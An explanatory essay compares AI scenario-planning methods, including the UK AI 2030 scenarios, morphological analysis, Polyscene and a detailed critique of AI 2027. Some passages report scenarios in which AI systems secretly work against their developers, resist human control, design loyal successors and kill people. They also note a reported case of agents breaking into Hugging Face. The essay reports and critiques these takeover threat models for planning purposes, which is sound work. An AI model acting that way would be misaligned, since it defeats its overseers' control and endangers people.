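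Kokotajlo has changed his mind about one important step since publishing the scenario, in which almost nothing serious happens until the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, because China would then take the offer more seriously and because a breakthrough might come during the negotiations. He changed his mind mostly because of other people's feedback, which they could give because the team had published a sequence of dated steps rather than a general appeal for "international cooperation on AI".

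### Wishful thinking

The usual objection to normative scenarios is that people come to believe in the future they want. The Plan A team doesn't seem to have overestimated its plan's chances. According to Hamamoto, five of the authors give something like Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and give an all-out race, which they consider the worst of the main options, a 25% to 50% chance. 80,000 Hours gives a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A. Kokotajlo raised a personal estimate from 15% to 18% after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, but still expects events to go worse than the plan.

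The team's hopes may have had more influence on what happens after the deal. The countries that sign it form a consortium, which then makes one wise decision after another. *Is it Actually a Deal?* asks whether the team is predicting this or hoping for it, since nothing in the design makes wise decisions likely. The team did at least include a branch in which regulators approve a dangerous system by mistake, which is how Kokotajlo thinks Plan A would most likely fail. But a reader who follows only the main story sees the regulators succeed.

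Alexander argues that governments cannot regulate AI sensibly unless they know what they are aiming for, and that hardly anyone can picture AI going well. Alexander also borrows the economist Milton Friedman's argument that real political change happens in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. These are good reasons to describe a goal in detail, but describing it does not make it more reachable. Someone still has to check each step towards it, which is easier if the writers mark which steps are recommendations, predictions or hopes.

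### More than one wanted future

Describing two desirable futures makes it harder to become attached to one. The Foresight Institute, an American nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, has described two for 2035. In its "Tool AI" pathway, people decide against building autonomous general AI and instead develop powerful systems that stay under human direction. The other pathway is called "d/acc", a term from the cryptocurrency pioneer Vitalik Buterin that is short for decentralised, democratic, defensive acceleration. In it, many groups build and share technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and defences against pandemics, so that no single company or government becomes too powerful.

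Tool AI and the d/acc pathway are both hopeful futures. Tool AI works only if nearly everyone who could build general AI holds back, so it needs enforceable limits, much as Plan A does. The d/acc pathway relies less on a central agreement, but its defences have to keep up with attackers who can use the same shared technology. Plan A combines parts of both, with its limits on development and its many competing companies, but it ends in superintelligence, which people who want Tool AI hope to avoid. A minister who reads all three has to decide which future to want, whereas planning that starts from only one has that choice built in.

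Planners can also work back from futures that nobody has chosen as a goal. Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future* describes a July 2026 meeting in Washington where 46 people from AI companies, trade unions and other organisations mapped two very different futures for AI and the economy. They then worked backwards to actions worth taking in 2026 in either case.

That approach would suit the mid-sized country. Its ministers cannot bring about a deal between the United States and China, which is the turning point of Plan A, so a backcast from 2040 would depend on a step they do not control. They can still look for actions that would be useful with or without the deal. Kokotajlo imagines inspectors from countries such as Singapore and Switzerland working in the new data centres. If the ministers trained inspectors now, they could offer them to the consortium, or have them inspect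 AI systems in the country's own hospitals if the deal never came.

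## The case for combining several uncertainties

The mid-sized country's ministers cannot control whether the United States and China reach a deal, how fast AI improves, who may use the best systems or how many jobs those systems take over. A pair of scenarios has to tie these uncertainties together, usually so that everything goes well in one future and badly in the other. People who prefer to combine several uncertainties argue that in the real future some may go well and others badly, and that the effect of one often depends on how another turns out.

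### The two-by-two grid

Suppose an American company offers to run the AI systems in the country's 400 hospitals for ten years at a fixed price. The advisers could test the offer with a grid:

1. **State the decision.** Ministers have to accept or refuse the contract in 2027. The advisers look ahead to 2032, when it would be half over.
2. **List the outside factors that could change the answer.** These include American export rules, the quality of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and the ageing of the population.
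3. **Set aside what is predictable.** Ageing matters a great deal to hospitals, but the advisers already know roughly how many people over 80 the country will have. They put the same figure in every scenario.
4. **Pick the two most important uncertainties.** Here they are whether the American government lets foreign hospitals use the best models, and whether open-weight models keep up with them.
5. **Define the ends of each axis.** "Keep up" might mean that the best open-weight model is less than six months behind.
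6. **Describe the four corners and try the contract in each.**

| | Open-weight models keep up | Open-weight models fall behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Access continues** | The contract works, but hospitals pay more than they need to | The contract is a bargain |
| **Access ends** | Hospitals switch to open-weight models, if they have the staff and computers to run them | Hospitals lose their best tools and cannot replace them |

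Losing access is a nuisance in the left column but an emergency in the right, so writers who contrasted only "access" with "no access" would have had to assume one of the columns, probably without noticing. The grid also shows a fourth option besides signing, refusing or negotiating the price. The government could sign and also train a small team to run open-weight models. This would help in the bottom left cell but do little in the bottom right, where hospitals would have to fall back on working without AI.

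### From four corners to millions of combinations

Two axes leave out everything else that might matter, and adding more axes quickly produces too many futures to read. Five factors with two values each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, and ten factors with five values each give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625.

Morphological analysis makes this manageable because analysts compare values two at a time. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair of factors has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so the analysts make 1,125 judgements. At a minute each, that takes about 19 hours. Judging every full combination at the same speed would take more than 18 years without a break. Each pair of values that the analysts reject rules out 390,625 combinations.

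Checking values only in pairs can miss contradictions among three values. A government can do any two of cutting taxes, raising spending and borrowing less, but it cannot do all three at once. Every pair would pass the check, so analysts also have to read each surviving combination as a whole.

### Britain's scenarios for 2030

The Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers and officials, used workshops and morphological analysis to prepare for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) sets out the result, which drew on more than 70 experts. The scenarios combine five uncertainties, which are how capable AI is, how accessible it is, how safe it is, how much people use it, and whether countries cooperate.

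The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), the updated set published in June, explains how the office chose the original scenarios. Two extreme outcomes for each uncertainty gave 32 combinations. Analysts tested each outcome against every other and removed 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. The experts then voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they judged most diverse and informative. Some cut was necessary because few officials would read 13 scenarios, but the eight rejected in the vote had also passed the consistency check.

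The 2026 update has six uncertainties because the office now treats job losses and AI adoption separately. Each has a scale from 1 to 5.

| Axis | A score of 1 in 2030 | A score of 5 in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all mental abilities |
| Distribution and access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best systems | Many compete, and everyone can afford the best systems |
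| Security | AI often evades control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI acts as intended, and misuse is rarer and milder |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and in certain sectors | AI runs throughout the economy with a lot of autonomy |
| Labour displacement | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces them |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Rivals still compete but share some standards |

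Each scale covers the range the office considers plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially better than those of mid-2026. Six axes with five points each allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, and the office wrote up five of them.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
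| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Progress slows after 2028 in both "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier". In "Slow Burn", AI brings little growth, and the job losses it causes fall mainly on junior workers. In "Open Frontier", cheap open-weight models help both small businesses and criminals, who attack faster than defenders can respond.

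In both "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", AI can do most of a remote employee's work. In the first, people stay involved in most tasks, companies use AI to produce more, and unemployment remains stable. In the second, two American companies dominate the market, only half of the British workers replaced by AI find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. In "Take-Off", the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually everything, and the leading system secretly resists human control while it runs critical infrastructure.

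This arrangement corrects a common mistake in scenario sets that contrast fast and slow progress, the assumption that the technology determines what happens to society. A minister can compare two futures with equally capable AI and see stable unemployment in one and recession-level unemployment in the other. But these two futures, "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", differ on all five other axes. If a retraining scheme succeeds in one and fails in the other, the minister still has to work out which difference was responsible.

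### Why the British set leaves out policy and likelihoods

The Government Office for Science kept British government policy out of the scenarios so that departments could use them to test their own policies. If "Augmented Growth" included a successful British retraining scheme, departments could not use it to find out whether the country needed one.

Scenario sets that leave out government policy tend to be gloomy. The Government Office for Science acknowledged in the first edition that the government was unlikely to do nothing until 2030. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require policy, so the office left out mostly benign scenarios. None of the five scenarios scored above 3 for cooperation. The office added a scenario called "Augmented Growth" in 2026 for balance.

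That addition shows how hard it is to keep policy out of a scenario. In "Augmented Growth", the EU and the Five Eyes countries have agreed on shared safety standards for the most capable systems. Britain is one of the Five Eyes, so the scenario assumes that its government joined the agreement. A minister deciding whether to join could not use the scenario to test that decision unless the office had left open whether Britain had signed.

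The office also gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It treats the future of AI as a case of deep uncertainty, which it believes planners cannot resolve by collecting more data or calculating probabilities. Omitting likelihoods encourages departments to take "Take-Off" as seriously as "Slow Burn", but it doesn't help them choose if they can prepare for only one.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, presents its scenarios through two variables: whether AI research automates itself and speeds up or reaches a plateau, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones control development. These variables have only four combinations, but the centre describes five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings.

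The two variables are mainly a guide for readers. To build the set, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could change important decisions, then looked for the most causally independent ones. It left out job losses, for example, because they depend largely on how autonomous AI becomes, and a global economic crisis, because it would matter mainly by reducing funding for AI research.

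Nine factors remained, and the centre turned each into a yes-or-no question. One was whether AI could make AI research at least three times faster. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China, would agree to restrict the most powerful models. The nine questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible combinations of answers. The team removed combinations containing pairs or triplets of answers that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten stories.

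Some of these exclusions are open to dispute. The team excluded 128 of the 512 combinations because they paired an arms race with no automated AI research. It reasoned that governments would not treat AI as a top security priority without such automation. But governments might start racing because they expect research to be automated later, or because they fear that the other side expects it.

Another exclusion involves the question of whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. For futures without an international agreement, the team ruled out a yes if any developer was at least a year ahead of all its competitors. This is correct if that developer is American. But the question does not clearly cover a Chinese developer with a year's lead, so the exclusion can remove that future by accident.

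The team also left out a future in which powerful open-weight models are not misused on a large scale. It considered this future plausible but thought misuse mattered more for policy, and it wanted to limit the number of scenarios. A minister using the set to decide whether to ban the release of such models would therefore see the harm a ban might prevent but much less of the benefit that would be lost. In one ending of Plateau, "A Bright Winter", open models keep AI cheap and widely available, but AI progress has stalled by then.

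The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict. Some of the 20 experts who commented on the drafts thought a long standoff was also possible, so the final Arms Race scenario can end either way. Like the British office, the centre decided not to give likelihoods.

### Scenarios from a survey

Before either of these sets, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, tried to use experts' ratings to choose which scenarios to write. They described the future of AI with 14 factors, such as the speed of progress and the state of international governance. Each factor had three or four possible values, which gave 15,116,544 combinations.

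They asked AI researchers and risk specialists to rate every value separately; 79 people rated likelihood and 42 rated impact. The team averaged the ratings of each pair of values, removed inconsistent and redundant pairs, and used a clustering algorithm to group the remaining 1,120 pairs by similarity of score. Each of the four resulting groups became a scenario. In the mildest, "Balancing Act", weak AI develops slowly and advanced AI is more than 40 years away. In the most severe, "Emergence", progress is sudden, a single centre controls it, and advanced AI arrives within 20 years.

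Grouping values by their scores can put two values in the same scenario because experts found them similarly alarming, even if neither makes the other more likely. Kilian and colleagues acknowledge that their scenario "Accelerating Change" combines good safety standards with a geopolitical situation that seems to work against them.

Averaging is also a poor guide to whether two things will happen together. Respondents rated the likelihood of human-level general AI at 0.51 and of a competitive transition to advanced AI at 0.55, which average to 0.53. If these were probabilities, the chance of both happening could be at most 0.51, and if they were independent it would be 0.51 × 0.55 = 0.28. The method does let readers inspect the ratings, which an unrecorded workshop discussion does not. But someone still has to turn the list of scores into a believable sequence of events.

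### Who chooses the axes

All these methods depend on an earlier judgement about what to vary. The textbook version of the scenario-axes technique assumes that a team can agree on the two most important uncertainties and use them as the axes for its scenarios. Susan van 't Klooster and Marjolein van Asselt observed a Dutch scenario project for their 2006 study *Practising the scenario-axes technique* and found that people working on it had different ideas of what the axes were for. Some treated them as the backbone of every scenario, and others as scaffolding to remove once the stories were finished.

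*Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* (Rafael Ramírez and Angela Wilkinson, 2014) makes a related distinction. Planners can use the diagram as a grid, whose axes divide up the possible outcomes, or as a set of frames, each offering a different way to understand the situation. Someone testing a hospital contract needs a grid with clear definitions, but four contrasting frames may be more useful for getting ministers to question their view of AI, even if the axes are loosely defined.

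The British scores also leave a lot of room for judgement. In the 2023 scenario about job losses, use of AI scored only 3. The Government Office for Science raised the score to 5 for the 2026 successor, "Transformation Economy", because so many firms would have to adopt AI before job losses became widespread. A combination that had passed the first consistency check later looked wrong to the office. The office also cut the safety score of the scenario that became "Take-Off" from 4 to 1, partly because the office had merged two of the earlier scenarios.

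The most useful axes for AI scenarios depend on the decision, so no single set is correct. When Britain's health department adapted the scenarios, it assumed high capability and varied the other factors. A ministry planning the electricity supply for data centres could not reasonably make the same assumption. A team can record which factors it rejected and why, as the Centre for Future Generations did, so that users facing a different decision can restore them.

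### Axes that move together

A grid works best when the axes are independent. Suppose the advisers crossed the speed of AI progress with the number of jobs lost. They would find it hard to explain slow progress with mass unemployment, and perhaps also rapid progress with no job losses. If they left out both combinations, they would have only two scenarios again, one with fast change and one with slow.

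In the glossary of the 2026 British set, the Government Office for Science says that axes should be independent, but it also explains how its six axes are connected. For example, more capable systems are likely to replace more workers, and poor cooperation between countries makes shared safety standards less likely. These links help writers produce believable stories but reduce the number of really different futures.

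Kilian and colleagues found something similar in their respondents' ratings. The values of their 14 factors fell into two groups, one leaning towards slow or widely distributed progress and the other towards sudden, centralised progress. The factors allowed more than 15 million combinations, but the ratings came close to a simple contrast between two futures. However, the groups are based on correlations between people's ratings, and may reflect how the respondents picture AI more than how the world works.

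Scenario writers can also trust such links too much. The British scenarios generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption, although the office warns that law, culture or limited access could keep adoption low. No scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score below 4. The set therefore leaves out a future in which very capable AI spreads slowly, roughly the future that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. O'Reilly included that future in a set of only two scenarios. Before the advisers leave out a combination, they should ask whether it is impossible or merely unfamiliar.

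### How much a small set can cover

In *Why the future of AI marks the end of scenario planning* (2023), Stefan Michel, a professor at the Swiss business school IMD, argues that AI involves too many uncertainties for scenario planning to work. He lists 24 technologies that interact with AI, from quantum computing to wearable devices, and counts 16,777,239 combinations (the number of possible subsets is actually 2²⁴ = 16,777,216). Michel thinks scenario planning is particularly effective with a single critical uncertainty, such as the price of oil. For AI, he recommends that companies instead learn by educating their staff, experimenting and evaluating the results.

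Planners do not need to follow every combination, so the number of combinations is a weak argument. Most of the 24 technologies do not affect the hospital contract, and planners can group many of the others by their effects. The ministers need to know whether hospitals will lose access to good models, and it matters less whether the cause is an export ban or a shortage of chips. Around 1970, Shell's planners were already combining uncertainty about the supply of gas with uncertainty about French oil policy.

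Experiments are useful to a company that can try a new system in one office and drop it if it fails. They help less with decisions that are hard to reverse, such as a ten-year contract, a power station or a treaty. Before making such a decision, ministers would still need to imagine the conditions in which they would regret it.

Michel is right that a handful of scenarios leaves out nearly all possible combinations. The five British scenarios make up one in 3,125 of the combinations that the scales allow. That fraction exaggerates the problem, because many of the others differ only by a point on one scale and would lead to the same decision. A better check is to look for a combination outside the set that would change the decision. For the hospital contract, that might be a future in which access continues but the American company goes bankrupt.

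### Letting a program look for different endings

Experts who vote for a diverse set of futures may still prefer ones that feel familiar. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) presents a program that automatically searches for different endings. An analyst first describes the actors, their goals, the actions they can take, and the conditions and effects of each action. The analyst then names the "drivers", the variables whose final values distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events.

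The program searches all the sequences of events that the rules allow and returns one story for each combination of final values, even if several routes lead to it. It rejects stories that contradict themselves, include an action the actor has no reason to take, end exactly as the user expected, or leave the user's main concern unchanged. It does not rank stories by likelihood, so familiar futures have no advantage over strange ones.

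The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's position in 1972. The drivers are whether the oil cartel holds together and whether war breaks out in the Middle East. With up to three events, the program finds two scenarios:

- War breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel imposes an embargo.
- The cartel splits, and the American economy grows.

A divided cartel with a war requires four events, so it appears only if the analyst raises the limit. Shell expected a united cartel at peace, so the program leaves that scenario out.

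Abdelwahed and colleagues then ran the program as if it were 1 January 2021, with China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States as the actors. These countries form 15 pairs, each of which could be at war or at peace, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. With up to five events allowed, the program reached eight of these combinations, and five pairs were at war in at least one of the eight. Three of these pairs had fought by the start of 2026: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States. Iran had not fought Ukraine, and Russia had not fought the United States. None of the ten pairs that were at peace in all eight combinations had fought.

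Someone who picked five of the 15 pairs at random would include all three wars only about 2% of the time. But the researchers chose the countries and wrote the rules after the wars had happened, and they present the exercise as an illustration rather than a standalone test. They also defined a war as any exchange in which each side struck the other's forces or territory, so a few days of strikes between Iran and the United States counted. All three conflicts were under way at once in June 2025, but none of the eight scenarios included that combination. Raising the limit to seven events added a future with both the Russia–Ukraine and the Iran–US wars.

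The program sometimes reached these endings by odd routes. In its version of the Russian invasion, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and then threatens Russia. That might not matter to a government deciding which wars to prepare for, but one hoping to prevent the invasion would learn little from this story.

Tests on four shipping routes had mixed results. For the Suez Canal, the program produced a scenario that ends with container ships diverted and the canal open, as happened from December 2023 after attacks in the Red Sea. But in the scenario, the ships divert because of a blockage, which the authorities later clear. The program also missed the car and tyre factories in Europe that stopped work in January 2024 because parts were late. The researchers suggest that a higher limit could reach such stoppages, but allowing seven events did not change the number of outcomes. None of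 the three outcomes for the Strait of Hormuz had happened by the start of 2026.

For the Panama Canal, the program correctly included a diversion but gave the wrong cause, a blockage instead of a drought. It also routed the ships around South America, whereas the shipping company Maersk moved one service's cargo across Panama by rail. The researchers' model had no railway, so the program could not have found that answer.

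## The case for one detailed story

People who write trajectory narratives care most about the events that lead to an ending, which Polyscene sometimes got wrong. They argue that a future can look reasonable as one cell in a grid but make no sense when someone tries to write, month by month, how the world gets there.

### How the authors built AI 2027

The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The group aimed for predictive accuracy and thought most claims about the future were too vague to check. They wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started over. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

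The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. A Chinese rival, DeepCent, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

| Date | What happens | Progress on algorithms, compared with no AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | OpenBrain's engineers use AI assistants | 1.5 times as fast |
| Early 2027 | OpenBrain trains Agent-2, and China steals it | 3 times |
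| March 2027 | Agent-3 automates coding | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Most of OpenBrain's human researchers have nothing useful to add | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 surpasses every human AI researcher and secretly works against the company | 50 times |

In October 2027 someone leaks the evidence against Agent-4 to the New York Times. A committee of company managers and government officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, and the AI Futures Project wrote an ending for each decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4, AI systems gradually come to run both countries, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer way of building AI, which works, and people stay in control.

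Eli Lifland and his co-authors wrote the race ending of *AI 2027* first and thought it more likely. Lifland explains in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety research, that they added the other ending to show what success might look like and which decisions it would depend on. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more certain of disaster than they were.

The story comes with separate forecasts on subjects such as computing power, the arrival of AI that can automate coding, and the goals that AI systems might develop. According to Lifland, the team more or less wrote the story to fit its forecast of computing power. For the AI's goals, the team listed several hypotheses and used the most likely one in the story, although they gave it only perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They finished the forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve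 after that, late in the project. Moving these events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so the team changed little, and these forecasts mainly explain the team's reasoning. A story with monthly dates takes much more work to revise than the axes of a grid, even when its writers have changed their minds.

### What writing down the steps reveals

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many policy proposals fail when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they help. One example is the goal of beating China to human-level AI. If an American company got there a year before China, the United States could sabotage Chinese laboratories, offer China a deal, or enjoy a year of economic growth until China caught up. People who simply want to "win the race" have not had to say which option they would choose, or whether any of them would make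 the country safer.

Another example is making AI companies legally liable for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain must either use a system that may be working against it or lose its lead to a rival two months behind. The threat of a lawsuit would hardly affect that choice. Liability might still prevent smaller harms, as the team accepts, but someone who fears a race to superintelligence would need another policy too.

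The team's best evidence comes from drafting the scenario that became Plan A. The writers wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could automate coding. When they reached that point in the story, they noticed that much of the technology for checking compliance did not exist yet. They went back, added a crash programme to develop it, and gave verification a higher priority in their real recommendations. This is an anecdote from people who favour the method, but it shows the kind of mistake that putting dates on events can reveal, and that an adviser could miss by only writing "high cooperation" on an axis.

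The hospital contract offers a smaller example. In the advisers' grid, hospitals that lose access to American models can switch to open-weight ones if they have the staff and computers. A dated story might run as follows:

- **1 March 2029:** The American government gives 30 days' notice that access will end.
- **2 March:** The health ministry orders computers. Every other country in the same position is ordering them too, and the supplier quotes six months.
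- **31 March:** Access ends.
- **Early September:** The computers arrive.

The hospitals are without AI for five months, but the ministers had planned to make sure every hospital could manage for three days. They may now want to buy some computers in advance, which would not have occurred to them if they had stopped at "hospitals switch to open-weight models".

Detail also helps critics say exactly where they disagree, which gives both sides something specific to investigate. The forecast behind AI 2027 estimated that the path to superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI doing the research, but only about a year with it. Steve Newman objected that almost every part of the research would have to speed up enormously, because a single slow part would hold up the rest. In a post answering its critics, the AI Futures Project endorsed a reply by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt.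 Greenblatt argued that if AI systems are better than the best human researchers at everything, no task is too hard for them to automate, and the only serious bottleneck is computing power for experiments.

Another critic, Peter Johnson, found that the team's timelines model predicted human-level AI within a few years even from an absurdly low starting point. The team admitted that they had built that part of the model quickly and roughly, though they still thought the trend behind it was real. They then revised the model and, in July 2025, moved its median a year and a half later.

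However, Newman and Johnson found these problems in the published models and numbers, and the story alone is harder to check. Saffron Huang, who works on AI's effects on society, complains in Reboot's *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted* that it is difficult to tell which claims in *AI 2027* rest on which research. The story also gives little sign of which details matter. *AI 2027* notes an important detail in a side box: if AI systems were still reasoning in plain English when they began to automate AI research, people could spot misbehaviour much more easily and the whole story would be more hopeful. China stealing Agent-2 in pieces from about 25 servers hardly matters, yet both read as events in the same plot. The AI Futures Project concedes that stories can draw debate towards minor points for this reason.

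### The conjunction problem

Each detail also makes a story less likely to come true as written. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so the full story is unlikely even though the writer has good reason to expect each step.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | All 5 steps happen | All 10 happen | All 20 happen |
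|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |

Adding detail tends to make a story feel more likely, even though it makes the story less likely to come true. The AI Futures Project acknowledges this in a footnote about the simulation heuristic, people's tendency to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it. The writers are at risk as well as the readers, since they have spent months imagining one future and very little time on the others. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) says that planners who use a single scenario are more likely to anchor on it, basing all their later estimates on their first one.

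Lifland answers that the team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail. Any real future will include many details that looked unlikely beforehand, so a realistic story has to include some too. The ending of a story is also more likely than the story itself. Suppose the ten steps have an 11% chance of all happening and end with AI doing most office work by 2030. If there is another 20% chance of reaching the same ending in some other way, its total chance is 31%. Ministers would be wrong to dismiss the ending because they doubted the story.

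Building a plan around one step in the story would be a different mistake. A retraining fund would be useful whichever route led to the job losses, but a plan for responding to China's theft of an American model in February 2027 would help only if something close to that happened.

### The most likely year and the median

Many readers took the title as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. The authors considered 2027 roughly the mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the years by which they thought it was as likely as not to arrive, were later.

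The most likely year and the median year can be several years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 8% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 47% over later years and "never". The most likely year is 2027, though there is an 80% chance that it's wrong. The median is 2030, because that is when the running total passes 50%.

In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that *AI 2027* moves too fast because it repeatedly picks the most likely next event. People who plan a building project this way usually finish late, because something goes wrong that was not the most likely event on any particular day. Harms lists a war over Taiwan, a terrorist attack and a criminal chief executive among the possible surprises. Harms thinks some surprises could speed AI up, but not by as much as others could slow it down.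 Harms put the most likely date for the story's loss of human control at the end of 2027 but the median at around 2030 or 2031, and wished *AI 2027* had made this distinction more prominent.

The AI Futures Project agreed about the distinction and gave an example in which a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest each have a 30% chance of happening. A writer who includes only likely events will leave out all three, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Lifland makes the same point about strange events in general. An event with a 3% chance each month is never the best guess for any month, but it has a 67% chance of happening at least once over three years. Lifland thinks the team should probably have included more such events, although critics could then have mocked whichever ones it chose.

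The authors' forecasts also differed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had a median of 2027 when the team began writing and 2028 when it published. Another author, in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027*, described the story as "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness prediction", which implies about an 80% chance that progress would be slower. A minister could not have learned this from the title or the plot. In November 2025 the team added a note to the top of the website explaining that 2027 had been the year it considered most likely and that its median forecasts were somewhat later.

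### Two powers, one company and a lucky ending

Only a few actors make important decisions in AI 2027. Harms objects that the scenario has a single leading company, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close together and researchers carry ideas between them. The AI Futures Project replied that most industries have a leader, and that when AI improves very fast, even a lead of a few months becomes a large gap in capability. One author later conceded that the race had turned out closer than they had realised, but still considered a single leader a reasonable guess.

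Huang objects more broadly that the United States, China, the president and the public each behave like a single, unified actor. A reader of the launch post, the AI Futures Project's *Our first project*, likewise expected many competing AI systems instead of one or two. Lifland thinks the number of systems may not matter much after a fast takeoff, because the outcome could depend entirely on who controlled the leading ones at the decisive moment. That reply depends on the takeoff being fast. Lifland's median for the time between automated coding and superintelligence is two years, but he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. Over ten years, other companies and countries would have time to catch up, make rules or form alliances.

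The framing matters to the mid-sized country because governments like its own have almost no influence in the story. European leaders hold summits and demand a pause, without effect. That may be realistic, but it is an assumption, and the ministers should not treat it as a finding.

The slowdown ending has drawn more criticism than the race ending. Harms thinks it depends on "wildly optimistic miracles". Another researcher, Wei Dai, asked why Agent-4 lets its overseers cut off its shared memory without resisting, when it is clever enough to see that they have caught it. Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He suggested that Agent-4 might be much better at AI research than at office politics, or that the committee might act before Agent-4 found out. If neither is plausible, he added, readers can take the objection as a reason to expect the race ending.

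Huang found it bleak that one committee vote separates extinction from a golden age, and noticed how little the slowdown ending relies on countries coordinating. The authors offer that ending as their best guess at how people could, with luck, muddle through from the same starting point, not as a plan they recommend. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a safer version, in which the world could slow down for longer than a few months, but couldn't make the politics believable.

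That failure is some evidence that good options are scarce by October 2027, at least in the world of AI 2027. It is weaker evidence about what governments can do earlier, because when both endings start, Agent-4 already runs much of OpenBrain and China has stolen Agent-2. AI 2027 could have branched in 2026, before either happened, and Plan A's main departure from events does start with a deal between governments. Branching late makes the choice dramatic, but it also makes the earlier steps seem fixed.

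### Being read and changing a decision

AI 2027 reached far more people than most scenario sets. Almost a million visited the website in the first few weeks, and the authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. In China, Sina Finance and The Paper carried an article about it with a timeline that omitted everything about China. The Centre for Future Generations asked the AI 2027 team for informal feedback while preparing its own five scenarios.

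Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He thinks people who took up AI safety because of the story probably have a clearer picture of the danger than they would have got elsewhere. The authors also offered prizes for alternative scenarios, hoping others would build on their work, but the entries disappointed him.

None of this shows that a government or company decided anything differently. Showing that would require knowing what officials intended before they read the story and what they did afterwards. Vance's interview shows how hard this is to judge. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on. In AI 2027, the committee members who vote to keep using Agent-4 have the same worry. Vance may have taken it from the story or held it for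 years.

### Whether a race story can encourage a race

Huang's main objection is that a prediction can affect the events it describes. If influential people read that a race is coming, they may start preparing to win it. Huang would have preferred the scenario to draw attention to the points where people could change the outcome.

Forecasts of other technologies have had this kind of effect. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers revised, gives the example of Moore's Law. It began as an observation about progress in computer chips. Chip companies then used it to plan their research, since any company that fell behind the predicted pace would lose to its competitors, and Gordon Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to the report, optimistic AI forecasts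 are likely to work similarly by attracting money and talent, but forecasts can also provoke regulation that changes the outcome in unintended ways.

A race story could do the same through fear. In AI 2027, American officials rebuff China's approaches about arms control and ask for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. A Chinese official who believed this would have a reason to speed up AI development, and so would an American official who believed China was about to steal the best model. But either might instead protect the models better or start talks sooner. The analogy with Moore's Law is imperfect, because chip companies wanted to hit their target, whereas no government wants the outcome in AI 2027's race ending. AI companies do want some of the earlier steps, such as automating AI research, but they were already working on those. Sarma and colleagues discuss forecasts in general and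 do not measure the effect of any race story.

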